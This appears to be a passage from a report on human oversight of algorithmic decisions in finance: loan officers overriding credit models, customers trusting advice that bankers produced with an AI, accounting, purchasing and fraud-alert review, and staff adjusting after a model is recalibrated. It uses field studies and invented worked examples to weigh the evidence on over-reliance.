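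The Zhejiang records left out rejected applications because Chinese data-protection law does not let the company keep them. Chen and colleagues consider this harmless, since officers rarely rejected an applicant whom the AI had approved, and in the other missing cases the officer and the AI agreed. Liu accepts this for the average result but not for the findings about personal knowledge. If officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they hear something encouraging in the interview, the records of approved loans will contain many encouraging notes, which may look more valuable than they are. He suggests that the company count how often officers reject the AI's approvals. A rate below 5% would be of little concern, but 20% to 30% would call for much more caution.

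A lender can partly get around this problem if it assigns applications to officers at random and counts rejections. Suppose two officers at the invented lender each get 1,000 applications. The first approves 700, of which 28 default, and the second approves 800, of which 43 default. Because the applications were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike. The second officer made 100 more loans and had 15 more defaults, so the extra loans defaulted at a rate of 15%, and this lender loses money on anything above 5%. The first officer was therefore probably right to be stricter, although nobody saw whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid. The calculation assumes that the second officer would have approved everyone the first did. It also needs large numbers of loans, since a few defaults either way would change the answer.

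The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This produces better evidence, but by the earlier arithmetic, a lender that lends to 100 people with an average default risk of 7% loses as much as it earns on 40 good loans.

Recalibration makes the gap worse, because when the lender raises its cut-off from 600 to 620, it stops lending to people who score between 600 and 619 and so stops learning how they repay. If the economy recovers a year later and these applicants become good risks again, the lender will have almost no direct evidence of it from its own loans. Loans that officers approve as exceptions won't fill the gap, because officers choose those applicants for their other strengths.

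Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty with investments, because the outcome doesn't depend on whether a particular customer followed the advice.

### A banker's name on the advice

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers built a machine-learning model that produced investment advice and showed this advice to the bank's advisers, who had the final say. The advisers changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall.

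In the second stage, the researchers approached customers visiting a branch and gave them money to invest. Each customer assessed the risk of the available loans and made a first decision. The researchers then gave the customer one of three kinds of advice at random: the AI's own advice, advice that bankers had produced with the AI, or the same joint advice labelled as coming from a human. The customer then made a final decision.

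Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They followed the joint advice about equally closely whether or not they knew that the banker had used AI, which suggests they did not think the AI improved the banker's advice. An additional online experiment pointed to emotional trust as the main reason people followed the joint advice more than the AI's. They felt more comfortable with advice that involved a person, and this mattered most when they were unsure.

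In this setting, customers gained financially from following the joint advice more, but they might have followed it just as readily if it had been bad. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recommendations are good, and that naming a banker leads customers to follow 15 more of the 100. If those 15 are typical, 12 are good and 3 are bad. Now suppose the supplier releases a new version of the model, only 40 of every 100 recommendations are good, and the banker doesn't notice. Naming her still leads customers to follow 15 more, but now 6 are good and 9 are bad.

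Attaching a person's name to advice can therefore raise trust even if that person does not check it. The bankers in the experiment did review the advice, and on average it got no worse. But an adviser who approves recommendations too quickly to check them properly gives customers the same reassurance and much less protection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that giving humans the final say can overcome customers' aversion to algorithmic advice "for better or worse".

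This matters for rules that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act. When a bank tells customers that an adviser has reviewed a recommendation, they may reasonably assume she would have caught a mistake. The bank can plant errors to check whether advisers catch them, as in the earlier test with loan files.

The customers were investing money they had just been given in a product new to them, so they may have been more willing to take advice than they would be with their own savings. The study also covered only one bank. People who already use and trust their local savings bank may respond more warmly to one of its bankers than customers of an online broker would to an adviser named on a screen.

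### Accounting, purchasing and alert review

Accountants also act on automated output, such as when software suggests which account an invoice belongs to. Researchers at Stanford and MIT studied accountants who used generative AI in 2025, but their study is mainly about productivity. Faster work is ambiguous evidence of over-reliance, because an accountant who closes the monthly books sooner may be spending less time on typing or less time on checking.

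To separate the two, an accounting firm would need to know which suggestions were wrong. It could ask a second accountant to code a random sample of invoices without seeing the software's suggestions, then compare her entries with those in the books. The sample should include suggestions that the first accountant accepted unchanged, because any errors she missed would be among them.

An experiment by Lu and three colleagues with a Chinese environmental technology company comes closer to measuring over-reliance at work. The company's buyers propose purchases to their managers. When the buyers saw the AI's recommendations, they put in less effort and relied on the AI too much, and costs eventually rose. When only the managers saw the recommendations, the buyers put in more effort and the managers worked more efficiently. The researchers attribute the buyers' extra effort partly to competition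 with the AI and partly to closer monitoring. Lu lists the work as a manuscript in preparation, so the results may change.

An accounting firm could use this arrangement too. A junior accountant would code an invoice unaided, and her supervisor would compare her entry with the software's suggestion and look into any difference. The software would save the firm less time than intended, but the firm would keep an independent human judgment.

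*Second Opinions* examines human review at LendingClub, where an algorithm prices loans and staff verify a random subset of borrowers. The study found that verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles. The staff's adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted.

A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so it could cause some defaults. The researchers conclude that the staff were better at recognising hidden risk, but also think that some of the rate increases may reflect caution or doubts about the AI's recommendations. The study is good evidence that reviewers can add information. But because chance determined which loans the staff reviewed, it provides no evidence that reviewers focus on the cases where the algorithm is least sure.

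When a fraud filter selects the payments that staff review, errors of omission are hard to measure because fraud is rare. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged payments is fraudulent, an investigator who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding any fraud, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. This may be why there is much less field evidence on missed alerts than on loans.

### Staff before and after a recalibration

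None of these studies followed financial staff before and after a model was recalibrated. The suppliers with the slider got a new way to depart from a model, and the officers in Zhejiang got a new system of evaluation, but the researchers did not examine how people responded to a change in what the model's output meant.

Chen and colleagues excluded loans from the second half of 2023, just after officers began working with the AI, because the officers probably needed time to get used to its recommendations. This was sensible for a study of how officers normally perform, but it left out the period when the researchers would have expected the most learning. Staff at a bank that recalibrates its models several times a year may often be in that early period.

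The closest evidence comes from food delivery, where Lu and three colleagues studied riders before and after a platform upgraded the algorithm that advises them. After the upgrade, experienced riders followed the advice more and made more deliveries an hour, but at first a smaller share arrived on time. Over the longer term, they learned to work with the new advice and their punctuality recovered.

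So even a useful upgrade can make experienced people temporarily worse at part of their job. Riders and the players in the game with the unreliable assistant also learn of their mistakes much sooner than loan officers do.

Staff may also have an advantage over a model that is out of date. Khoei, who studies US car loans, argues that automated systems need time to recalibrate after a large economic shock, whereas human underwriters can respond to news immediately. If that is right, loan officers should override the model more often just after a shock and less often once analysts have recalibrated it, which they can do only if someone tells them when the recalibration happened.

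What loan officers have learned can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write theirs. When 15% to 30% had used one, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications read so much alike that the writing no longer helped evaluators tell borrowers apart. The evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and made worse decisions. An officer who had learned to treat a carefully written application as a sign of a careful borrower would have to stop relying on it.

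The invented lender could run the missing study on recalibration without waiting for anyone to default, because approvals of applicants who score between 600 and 619 should become rare as soon as the cut-off rises to 620. It could send the notice to every branch and, in a random half of them, also show the old and new default risks side by side on screen. If officers who see both risks wrongly approve 5% of applicants in that range in the first month, and the other officers approve 30%, the lender will know by July that the notice alone was not enough.
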